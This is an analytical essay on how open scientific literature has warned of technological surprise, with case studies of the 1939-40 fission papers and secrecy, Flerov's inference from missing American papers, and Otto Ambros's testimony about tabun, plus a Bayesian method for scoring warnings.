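# How Well Open Sources Have Warned of Technological Surprise, and What This Means for Monitoring AI

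## What counts as a warning and how to score one

Open-source intelligence is the practice of drawing conclusions from material that anyone may lawfully and publicly obtain, in order to inform a decision. This material includes newspapers, scientific papers, patents, official speeches, commercial satellite images and goods on sale. Governments use it to follow foreign armies and industries, and companies, journalists and private researchers use it too. The term is unrelated to open-source software. For technology, the most important material is the *open literature*, meaning published scientific and technical work, including papers, preprints (papers posted before journal review), patents, theses and conference talks.

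A baker who wonders whether a nearby supermarket will start baking its own bread can do open-source intelligence over a weekend. She reads the planning notices, finds the chain advertising for bakers, and sees a new flue on the roof. If she decides not to lease a second shop because of what she found, she has turned public information into intelligence.

Official definitions of open-source intelligence differ slightly in what they include. *H. R. 1815* (2005), a bill before the U.S. Congress, based it on publicly available information, which a House subcommittee took at a hearing that year to mean whatever any member of the public can lawfully obtain. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, adds commercially available information. This brings in satellite images and trade databases, which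 cost money but don't require spying. *The Evolution of Open Source Intelligence (OSINT)* (Schaurer and Störger, 2013) requires both the source and the means of collection to be open and legal for the public, which rules out hacking.

### How governments came to read foreign science

The American effort began with radio. The CIA analyst Mercado recounts in *Sailing the Sea of OSINT in the Information Age* that Princeton University started monitoring foreign short-wave broadcasts in 1939, and that a new federal monitoring service built on that work in 1941. Collecting print took longer. War had closed the international book trade just when officials wanted foreign newspapers, scientific periodicals and industrial directories, according to American Heritage, and soon after Pearl Harbor President Roosevelt created a committee to acquire foreign publications. The historian Peiss (2020) writes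 in *Why the U.S. Sent Librarians Undercover to Gather Intelligence* that no one had a well-defined plan for the microfilm specialists the committee sent to war.

Before the war ended, US Army intelligence set up a section to search captured Russian and German documents for information on the Soviet Union, as Bagnall describes in *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes*. By the late 1950s, the CIA and the Air Force were learning a great deal from the growing number of Soviet books and journals. In the early 1960s, one insider quoted by Mercado judged that open sources probably supplied most of the information for military intelligence on the country. East German intelligence also translated the American trade journal *Aviation Week*, nicknamed "Aviation Leak". Given this history, *The rise of open-source intelligence* (Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi,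 2025) describes the recent boom as an evolution of traditional intelligence practice rather than a revolution.

Many professionals never accepted open-source material as intelligence. Mercado cites a retired CIA operations officer who defined intelligence as stolen information. An analyst who discounts evidence because it is public will miss things that were in plain view.

### Kinds of technological surprise

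A *technological surprise* is a technical capability that appears earlier, in a different place or in a different form than the people it affects expected. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. The same event can therefore surprise some people and not others. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked the US policy community but not most AI researchers, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin's *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026).

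The Army study sorts surprises into four types, using a list from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* records that the agency supplied the list to a 2009 symposium whose participants had found no standard definition.

- **Type 1** is a major breakthrough in science or engineering. These are rare. The example is the stealth aircraft, which the United States developed in secret from the 1970s and flew in the 1991 Gulf War.
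- **Type 2** is the revelation of progress that someone had made in secret, such as Britain's wartime breaking of the German Enigma cipher with the help of a machine, the Bombe.
- **Type 3** is a surprise of timing: a known technology advances faster than others thought it would. The National Academies give British radar in 1940, which they rate above its German counterpart in range and accuracy.
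- **Type 4** is a new use of available means. Germany's heavy tanks did not yet exist when it invaded France in 1940. Its advantage lay in concentrating the tanks it had, with infantry and aircraft in support.

The types overlap. Stealth, for instance, was both a breakthrough and secret progress, and it also had public roots. The National Academies note that it drew on pioneering work by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so some of the science came from the country it surprised. The list is still useful for deciding where to look. A breakthrough is likely to have precursors in the open literature. Secret progress may show only indirectly, in purchases or in people who move. Surprises of timing call for evidence about pace and schedules. A new use of old equipment may leave nothing in the technical journals, but *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*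 (John and Stein, 2010), a study for the US Department of Defense, found that the signs often lay in written military doctrine or in live exercises.

A different division concerns what the surprised party had thought possible. The former Israeli intelligence officer Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, calls a surprise *situational* when it comes from a known threat that seemed improbable at the time. Israel's analysts in 1973 had ample signs that Egypt and Syria meant to attack, and explained them away. A *fundamental* surprise comes from a scenario that analysts had never considered possible. His example is the atomic bomb for Japan's leaders, who knew of the technology but thought it infeasible and did not expect the Americans to achieve it. (By his own definition this is a borderline case, since the Japanese had considered the bomb and dismissed it.)

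The distinction matters for monitoring because an intelligence service collects on the subjects it already worries about, and what it collects then confirms the worry. Bar compares this to searching only under the streetlight. In a known contest someone is at least reading the right journals, but before a fundamental surprise the decisive paper may sit in a library for years because no analyst has a reason to open it. John and Stein put less weight on imagination. They think somebody has usually thought of the danger, and the bigger failure is that no one decides which of hundreds or thousands of dangers to act on.

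### When, where, and with what purpose

*Strategic warning* is notice that a development is feasible or under way, without a date. *Tactical warning* is notice of when and where a particular event will happen. The open literature is much better suited to strategic warning, because a paper can show that a device would work but rarely gives the date of its first use.

*Lead time* is the interval between the first public evidence and the event it pointed to. Only part of it is usable, because someone has to find the evidence, persuade others and then prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how intelligence warnings succeed and fail, cites the political scientist James Wirtz's point that a warning loses its value once too little time remains to mobilise defences. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of the attack. Weapons procurement takes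 far longer than mobilisation. Participants in the National Academies' 2009 symposium said that most technical intelligence looked about five years ahead, while buying a major new system took around twenty. Five years' notice therefore leaves plenty of time to change tactics but is of little use for designing a new aircraft.

Evidence about *capability*, what someone could do, also differs from evidence about *intention*, what they mean to do. Technical publications mostly provide evidence about capability. This is clearest for *dual-use research*, which has legitimate purposes but whose results could also cause harm. The same paper may come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons laboratory. John and Stein examined two developments that surprised the United States, the launch of the Sputnik satellite and the Soviet germ-weapons programme. In both cases, the relevant technology was in the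 open literature and American officials knew of Soviet activity. They went wrong by assuming that Soviet leaders shared their priorities.

The opposite mistake is to infer a capability from a reputation. In 2002 US intelligence judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, it did so because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had practised deception and had repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors. All of that was true, but US forces found no programme after the invasion.

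### The scores

The score for a past event depends on whether enough evidence was public beforehand and whether anyone drew the right inference from it. A separate score covers false alarms.

| Score | Public evidence beforehand | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Heeded warning | Sufficient | Someone drew the right one |
| Unread warning | Sufficient | Those who needed it did not find or believe the evidence |
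| Miss | Insufficient | A lucky guess does not change the score |
| False alarm | Taken to show a capability or programme that did not exist | Wrong |

The same event can be scored differently depending on whose inference is being judged. In the early 1950s, analysts who read communist propaganda for the CIA began to see signs of a split between Moscow and Beijing. According to Mercado, some officers on the agency's covert side dismissed the same open evidence as disinformation well into the 1960s. This counts as a heeded warning for the analysts but an unread one for the covert officers, so a score means little unless it names the audience.

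Ikani rejects this kind of sorting. She argues that success and failure are labels people attach afterwards, and that outcomes lie on a spectrum, which she divides into five levels from full success to complete failure. She also grades a warning on three dimensions: whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the message reached the right people, and whether decision-makers were receptive. The US warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not stop the invasion or convince Paris or Berlin, but they count as a success on her scale because Washington received and accepted an accurate account in time to consider its options.

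Her objection is fair when applied to the category of unread warning, which groups a journal that no one opened with a memorandum that a minister threw away. Those failures have different remedies, so anyone describing an unread warning should specify where it broke down. The coarser scores are still reasonable for judging open sources. They isolate what the public evidence could support, which mostly falls under her analytical dimension, and for many older cases the records of who told whom are too thin to grade on five levels.

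Ikani quotes the paradox that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because a government that acts in time may prevent what it was warned about. We therefore count a warning as a false alarm only if the capability or programme did not exist, not simply because no harm followed.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Whether evidence was sufficient is a question about probability, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. In its odds form the rule is:

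posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the evidence.

Suppose the baker puts the odds that the supermarket will bake its own bread at 1 to 20, then sees the advertisements for bakers. A chain with such a plan would advertise, say, 80 per cent of the time, and a chain without one 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to staff another branch. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 8 to 20, a probability of about 29 per cent. The advertisements are good evidence, but the plan still probably does not exist. If the flue has a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds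 become 2 to 1 in favour. This second step is valid only if, among chains that advertise for bakers, those with the plan are still five times as likely to have a flue. If the chain might be opening a café, which would explain both the advertisements and the flue, she has counted some of the same evidence twice.

The number of reports matters much less than their likelihood ratio. A hundred articles that would have appeared anyway have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. The rarity of the threat also matters a great deal. If a monitor watches 1,000 research groups, 10 of which are working on a weapon, for a sign that appears in 80 per cent of weapons groups and 10 per cent of the rest, the monitor will flag 8 weapons groups and 99 others. A history that leaves out false alarms omits those 99, which makes it of little use to anyone building a warning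 system.

Evidence is sufficient if a competent reader, using only the material available at the time, could have raised their estimate of the odds enough to justify acting. The odds required depend on the action. Asking a specialist to look more closely is justified at much lower odds than starting a rival weapons programme.

### Hindsight, secrecy and famous cases

Once an event has happened, its precursors are easy to pick out, and equally promising leads that went nowhere are easy to forget. John and Stein reproduce a *New York Times* piece of 9 October 1903 that put a working flying machine one to ten million years away. On the same day, Orville Wright noted in his diary that assembly had begun. The prediction looks foolish now because we know the Wrights flew that December, but readers in October had a long run of failed machines to go on, and skeptics had been right about all of them.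 Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that reports of a breakthrough are hard to tell from error at the time, and they cite cold fusion, which would have overturned the physics of energy had it been real. Correcting for hindsight is tedious because it means fixing a date, admitting only what was public by then, and asking how often similar evidence had led to nothing.

Secrecy skews the record because, as Ikani notes, intelligence successes are less visible than failures and often stay classified. A service that learned something important from a foreign journal has good reason to keep quiet, because the journal might stop printing such material. When American newspapers complained that Soviet technical publications were going to waste in the Library of Congress, even the CIA's rebuttal, Pughe's *The Dust That Isn't There*, was confidential, and the agency released it only in 1993.

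Closed organisations also hide the advances themselves. A *secret lead* is the time between a closed organisation getting a result and outsiders publishing it. During that time, an outside historian cannot know there is a case to score. Britain kept the Bombe secret until the mid-1970s. An AI company with an *internal model*, one it uses but has not released, may have the same kind of lead.

Even among the cases that become public, researchers mostly study the famous ones. Ikani observes that scholars of warning have concentrated on single failures such as Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The literature on technology similarly returns to Sputnik. Researchers seldom study advances that arrived roughly when specialists expected them, or alarms that an analyst raised one week and quietly dropped the next.

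No one can compute an overall success rate for open sources from a record of famous surprises. If twelve of twenty such surprises had ample public evidence beforehand, the figure of 60 per cent would depend as much on which cases historians chose as on how well open sources warn. A true rate would require a list of all important advances, including the dull and the still-secret ones, and measuring the reliability of an alarm would require a list of all alarms, but neither list exists. The cases can still help compare kinds of evidence by showing how a given sign came about, what innocent explanations it had, and whether those explanations were common enough to make it worthless.

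## Published discoveries: nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists published freely on nuclear fission for most of 1939, but in the spring of 1940 American physicists began to withhold their most important results. Fission is therefore an unusually good test of the open literature, because we can compare what outsiders concluded from the published papers with what insiders learned a few months later.

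### From fission to a chain reaction

In late 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei, and detected barium, a much lighter element. *Nuclear Fission* (1940), a review article, dates the first publication of this result to 6 January 1939. Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained it in February, in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*. A heavy nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid, and a neutron that enters it can make it move violently enough to divide. The two halves then repel each other and fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy, whereas even energetic chemical reactions release only a few electronvolts per atom.

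That energy was of no practical use as long as physicists had to supply a neutron for every fission, so they needed a reaction that supplied its own neutrons. If each fission releases neutrons that cause two more, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and to 1,024 at the tenth step. After 80 steps the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. If each fission causes only 0.9 more on average, 1,000 fissions lead to 900, then 810, and to fewer than one by the eightieth step.

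A chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released and how many were lost. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium. A larger lump loses a smaller share this way, and the smallest mass that can sustain the reaction is called the *critical mass*. Other neutrons are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which slow neutrons split easily. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them.

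The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), divides the discoveries behind the bomb into published and unpublished ones. These are the main ones:

| Result | Date | Status | What followed from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons split uranium | January 1939 | Published | A large new source of energy existed |
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Published | A chain reaction was conceivable |
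| Each fission releases roughly two to four | March and April 1939 | Published | A chain reaction was worth investigating |
| Slow neutrons split uranium-235 | 1939 | Published | Separating this isotope would help |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | Withheld | Graphite and natural uranium could make a reactor |
| A reactor would make plutonium, another bomb material | Spring 1940 | Withheld | A bomb need not depend on separating uranium-235 |
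| A few kilograms of uranium-235 would explode | Spring 1940 | Withheld | A bomb could be small |

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction years before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He patented the idea and had the British government keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and Weart notes that they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

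Szilard was in the United States when he heard about fission, and he wanted to keep any discovery of neutron emission from the Germans. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" When pressed, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard disagreed with Fermi about the odds, since he thought neutron emission very likely, but Rabi's point was that Fermi's own estimate was high enough to justify precautions.

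On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing and that a cable might follow. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed Szilard had given up the idea.

Meanwhile both groups looked for the neutrons. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, exposed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide to slow neutrons and counted the fast ones that came out. Their detector registered about 50 pulses a minute, but only about 5 when they screened the uranium with cadmium, which blocks slow neutrons. They attributed the difference to neutrons from fission and roughly estimated the yield at two per fission. Fermi's team found neutrons by a different method. Both teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay printing them.

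Then the French published their own discovery of the neutrons in *Nature*. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed because the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. On 31 March his ally Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* had agreed to help.

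Joliot declined in early April. By Weart's account, the French doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, and they feared that losing priority would cost them funding to develop nuclear power. They also expected the private copies to reach Germany. And they had read in a news release that a group in Washington had already reported the same neutrons. The release was wrong, because the Washington neutrons came from the later radioactive decay of the fragments and were too few to sustain a chain reaction.

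Columbia then let its papers go to print. According to Szilard, this was partly because Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, and assumed they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist in confidence. The secrecy plan thus failed partly because people in both Paris and New York overestimated how much was public.

### Who acted on the April paper

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. This was too high, as the true figure is about 2.5, but many physicists who read the paper now thought a chain reaction was a real possibility.

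Some scientists went to their governments within days. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives the fullest account. In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College thought a bomb was unlikely but worth checking. By 26 April the minister coordinating defence had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. In Germany, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. A separate letter to the education ministry led to a conference on 29 April, which decided to secure all the uranium in the country. When war began that September, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted solely to fission.

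These British and German readers heeded the April paper as a warning. Its effect in the Soviet Union is less clear. Weart says only that it may have prompted the physicist Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, finds no Soviet equivalent of the letter that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt in August 1939. The Soviet Union had just signed a pact with Germany, and Soviet scientists saw applications of fission as a long-term goal.

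In 1940, the Soviet geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and his former pupils Vitaly Khlopin and Alexander Fersman wrote to the Academy and to senior officials about the danger of Germany and the United States dominating nuclear technology. The Academy set up a Commission on the Uranium Problem that year. Vernadsky had sought state support for work on radioactive minerals for decades, so foreign competition was also a convenient argument for him, but it did not persuade officials to provide much money. The Soviet Union had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940, and in June 1941 Vernadsky complained in his diary that the subject was still a niche concern.

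### Reasons for doubt

Many of the best-informed people thought a bomb was unlikely. Otto Frisch, who had helped explain fission, at first reasoned that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, there would be no uranium deposits left. His argument was sensible for ore in the ground but did not rule out a reaction in purified or separated material.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose work identified uranium-235 as the isotope that slow neutrons split, accepted that a chain reaction in the pure isotope could wreck everything for miles around, but he did not believe anyone could separate enough of it. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb", he told colleagues in April 1939. He estimated the difficulty well, but he did not foresee that a country would make an effort on that scale, as the United States did in a project that eventually cost two billion dollars.

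According to Weart, physicists in 1939 conceived of the bomb as tons of natural uranium. The French thought such a weapon was many years away, if it was possible at all, and Weart agrees that they were entirely correct about this design. Physicists openly discussed separating uranium-235 at a meeting in Washington that April, so Weart goes a little far in adding that no one had seriously considered separating much of it. But they pictured large amounts. Wendell Furry of Harvard spoke of a mass of the isotope a yard across. At the density of uranium metal, a sphere that size weighs more than seven tons, and extracting it would take over 1,000 tons of natural uranium even if nothing were lost. Furry was illustrating the power of an explosion rather than estimating the smallest possible bomb, but his example shows the scale on which people were thinking.

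Newspaper readers also had reason for doubt because they had read similar claims before. Badash and colleagues trace predictions of limitless atomic energy, and of atomic catastrophe, back to the first years of the century. The press grew excited again in 1932, when physicists in Cambridge split lithium nuclei with a machine that used far more energy than the splitting released. The following year Ernest Rutherford, who headed the laboratory, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". Given this record, another excited article was weak evidence. In May 1939, for example, a *New York Times* reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide.

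The neutron measurements were much stronger evidence, because they could easily have shown that fission released fewer than one neutron on average, which would have made a chain reaction impossible.

### What the journals left out

Early in 1940 Szilard read a new paper by Joliot on a mixture of uranium and water. According to *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft of Szilard's memoirs, he concluded that the mixture came very close to a chain reaction and that replacing the water with graphite, a form of carbon, would probably be enough to produce one. When Szilard asked Fermi what he had made of the paper, Fermi said, "Not much."

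Szilard sent his graphite calculations to the *Physical Review* in February and told Einstein he would publish them unless the government acted. The government's uranium committee met again and asked him to hold the paper back. Judging American progress by how much Americans talked about fission would have been misleading. Szilard recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, no one in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium.

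That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it extremely low. Szilard suggested keeping the value secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department, George Pegram, took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Soviet, French and British scientists also neglected carbon.

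Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is possible, but a correct value for carbon would have brought the Germans closer to a reactor, and they would still have had to build an industry to make a bomb. It is safer to conclude that several competent groups misjudged what was practical because one number was not published.

In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had carried out the first step in Turner's process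 without seeing its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, who was already writing to journal editors to propose voluntary censorship. Editors would send him any fission paper they were unsure about publishing, and a small committee would decide whether to print it. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was purely voluntary.

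The last of the withheld results came from Britain, where wartime secrecy already applied. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235. Even the Soviet Union's small stock of natural uranium contained about ten kilograms of the isotope, though no one there could extract it.

### Possible, but how near?

The open literature gave ample strategic warning that a bomb might be possible. *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939), published in *Nature* in May 1939, described the danger that a system rich in uranium might explode. A month later the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that the uranium in a large enough mass would react within a ten-thousandth of a second. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known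 that such weapons were conceivable.

The open literature gave a much poorer idea of how near the bomb was. Britain is the best test, because it had the physicists, the motive and the published papers, yet by the autumn of 1939 it was close to abandoning the subject. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be made, and Winston Churchill's friend Frederick Lindemann gave similar advice. Frisch and Peierls's secret calculation revived the work. Public assessments changed more slowly. In July 1940 the subtitle of Copperud's *Is Atomic Energy Nearer?* (1940), in *Scientific American*, still called immediate development unlikely.

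Most readers of the open literature therefore failed to see how near a bomb was, even though much of what Frisch and Peierls needed was already public. Peierls had published the mathematics of critical mass in 1939, after satisfying himself that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely, and Bohr and John Wheeler published a quantitative theory of fission that September. An excellent theorist who thought to ask about pure uranium-235 could have worked out much of the answer from these and other open publications, but very few people asked.

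Second, insiders did not know how near the bomb was either. By November 1941 the American government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Many physicists in 1939 expected that the next generation would build any such weapon, but an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima a little over six years after the April paper.

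For most of those six years, foreign readers had almost no new American work on fission to read. They could still notice its absence, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942.

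## When publications stop: Flerov's letter and the German nerve agents

When papers on an active research subject stop appearing, the work may be continuing in secret. Drawing that conclusion from the missing papers is an *inference from silence*. A censor can hold back a paper but can't easily hide the gap it leaves, so the method suits the subjects that governments most want to protect. However, papers also stop appearing for many other reasons. Flerov correctly inferred a secret American project from missing fission papers. According to a well-known story, German chemists made the same kind of inference about Allied nerve gas and were wrong, though the best record of what one of them told Hitler contains a different argument.

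### Flerov's letter

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working under Igor Kurchatov, discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without a neutron from outside. They had been measuring the fission of uranium, and when they took away their neutron source, the detector kept registering fissions. After Germany invaded in June 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to other war work and nuclear research stopped. Flerov trained as an air force engineer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he gave a seminar in Kazan during his training and argued for restarting the research. The seminar impressed at least one physicist in the audience but did not get the research restarted.

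His next argument was based on what Americans were not publishing. According to a summary in The New York Review of Books, the historian David Holloway writes that Flerov found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and concluded that there was a secret project. In another version, which the bookseller Ptak quotes, Flerov inferred this from the lack of any American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission. That would have been much weaker evidence, since readers ignore most papers for ordinary reasons.

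Soviet specialists had a good idea of what was normally published in the field. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), which urged the commissar in February 1941 to pursue atomic weapons, opened by citing numerous recent research papers, most of them published abroad. Flerov was also right to think the missing work existed. After the war, the *Physical Review* printed papers it had withheld, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

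Flerov first wrote to Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a gun-type bomb, which would fire one piece of uranium into another to exceed the critical mass. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He warned that if the West built a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home.

Flerov could infer less from the silence about the size of the American effort. American physicists had begun withholding results on their own initiative, well before their government spent much on uranium. In early 1941, the gap in publications showed that they thought fission too dangerous to discuss, but a reader who inferred a huge bomb project from it would have been wrong.

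### What moved Stalin

Popular accounts often credit the letter with starting the Soviet bomb programme. The website Sonicbomb, for example, dates the official start to April 1942, when Stalin received the letter. But according to the same page, a Soviet spy obtained the MAUD Report, a secret summary of British plans for a bomb, in 1941.

Historians give espionage most of the credit for the Kremlin's change of mind. Soviet leaders had assumed that no one could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that secret reports on British and American efforts began to change this view shortly after the German invasion. A review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* says that Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, first drew Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942. No one knows whether Stalin saw Flerov's letter,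 and a writer in *The New York Review of Books* doubts that it would have made a difference by itself.

The dates fit this reading, since the government order to organise work on uranium came in September 1942, five months after the letter, and *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) dates the decision to found Kurchatov's laboratory to February 1943. The Wilson Center Digital Archive gives the scientists more credit and says that Stalin started the programme, which was still small, in response to both their prodding and the intelligence reports.

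The letter could have helped corroborate spies' documents, which may be planted, because Flerov had reached a similar conclusion without seeing any of them. But none of these accounts shows that anyone in Moscow used it this way. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that intelligence instead prompted the authorities to recall Flerov from the front in 1943, by confirming the Western work.

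The gap in the journals mattered more outside the secret services. *An Early History of Heavy Water* calls Flerov's observation the first clue Soviet scientists had of what was going on in the West, which is plausible because the physicists were not yet reading the spies' reports. Flerov took the gap as a warning and acted on it, but for Stalin open sources at most supplemented what his spies had stolen.

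### What Ambros told Hitler

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for insecticides at the German company IG Farben, made tabun, a compound extremely poisonous to people as well as insects. It was the first of the *nerve agents*, which block the enzyme that clears away a chemical messenger between nerve cells. Nerves then keep firing, and the victim soon stops breathing. Two years later Schrader made sarin, which was ten times as toxic (von Hippel, 2022). Germany went on to produce more than 12,000 tons of tabun (*Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*), and the Allies knew nothing about it.

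Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, headed the armaments industry's committee on chemical weapons. On trial after the war, he told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal about a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943. Ambros had presented a table showing how much gas the General Staff wanted, how much Germany was making and how much was in stock. For most types, production was less than half what the generals wanted. Hitler wanted to know what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany could. Hitler accepted this but said Germany had a monopoly in tabun.

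Ambros disagreed, saying he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad". He testified that he gave Hitler two reasons: tabun had been publicised as early as 1902, and sarin and the other substances appeared in patents. He also testified that if Germany used these gases, other countries could very soon copy them and produce much larger quantities.

This argument rests on what chemists had published, and his account of the meeting does not mention any halt in publication. Even if the Allies did not have tabun in May 1943, the prospect that they would soon copy it was a reason not to use it first.

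His facts were partly right. *Pharmacists Adolf Schall and Ernst Ratzlaff and the synthesis of tabun-like compounds* (Petroianu, 2014) traces a very close relative of tabun to a doctoral student in Rostock in 1898. The student's supervisor published a corrected structure in 1903, and a Soviet book repeated the method in 1940. Neither the student nor his supervisor knew the compound was toxic. Germany kept the 1937 patents on tabun secret, and they became public only in 1952 and 1953.

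The chemist Frank Dinan thinks Ambros lied. In HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, he reports searching the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 without finding tabun, and argues that a member of IG Farben's board must have known that the patent was secret. The second argument is stronger than the failed search, because a chemist speaking from memory could easily confuse tabun with its near relative, and 1902 with 1903. The testimony is also less trustworthy because Ambros was a defendant, and it suited him to appear as the man who had talked Hitler out of gas warfare.

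Ambros was close to the truth about the Allies' ability to catch up. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds* (Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues, 2025) describes how two German chemists published the toxicity of some related phosphorus compounds in 1932. A British team built on this work to make a nerve agent called DFP in 1941, although it was much less deadly than tabun, and a Soviet chemist made sarin independently in 1944. The open literature was enough to start foreign chemists working toward nerve agents. But the claim that the Allies already knew of tabun in May 1943 was a false alarm.

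It is hard to say how much this false alarm mattered, because there were other reasons not to use gas. Hitler had been temporarily blinded by it in 1918 and was averse to using it, and the Allies had large stocks of older gases and repeatedly threatened retaliation. Ambros testified that some of Hitler's circle raised the idea again in August 1944, so the meeting had not settled the question.

### The story about DDT

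Von Hippel, drawing on a later history of chemical warfare, suggests that Ambros may have thought the Allies had nerve gases because American journals had stopped publishing on them. The censors were actually blocking work on the insecticide DDT. Dinan (2015) goes further and says that Ambros stated the inference at the meeting, claiming that phosphorus insecticides had vanished from the Allies' scientific literature since 1939. The Nuremberg testimony contains no such statement.

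The story is doubtful because tabun and sarin are phosphorus compounds, whereas DDT is a chlorine compound, as Time's *Science* column told its readers when censorship ended in June 1944. Removing every paper on DDT would have left the papers on phosphorus chemistry in place. Goebel (2023), in *A History Of Chemical Warfare (2)*, avoids this problem by wrongly calling DDT an organophosphate. Dinan's version, in which the Allies classified all research on insecticides, is more defensible.

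The timing also makes DDT censorship harder to accept as the explanation. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (1944), a press release from Geigy, the Swiss company that developed DDT, Geigy told the American military attaché in Berne about DDT's value against typhus in August 1942. The US military also imposed a secrecy order on Geigy's patent application. If the censorship dates from around August 1942, it was less than a year old when Ambros met Hitler and cannot explain a silence that began in 1939. According to American Heritage's *Deadly Dust*, the US Army added DDT to its supply lists in the same month as the meeting.

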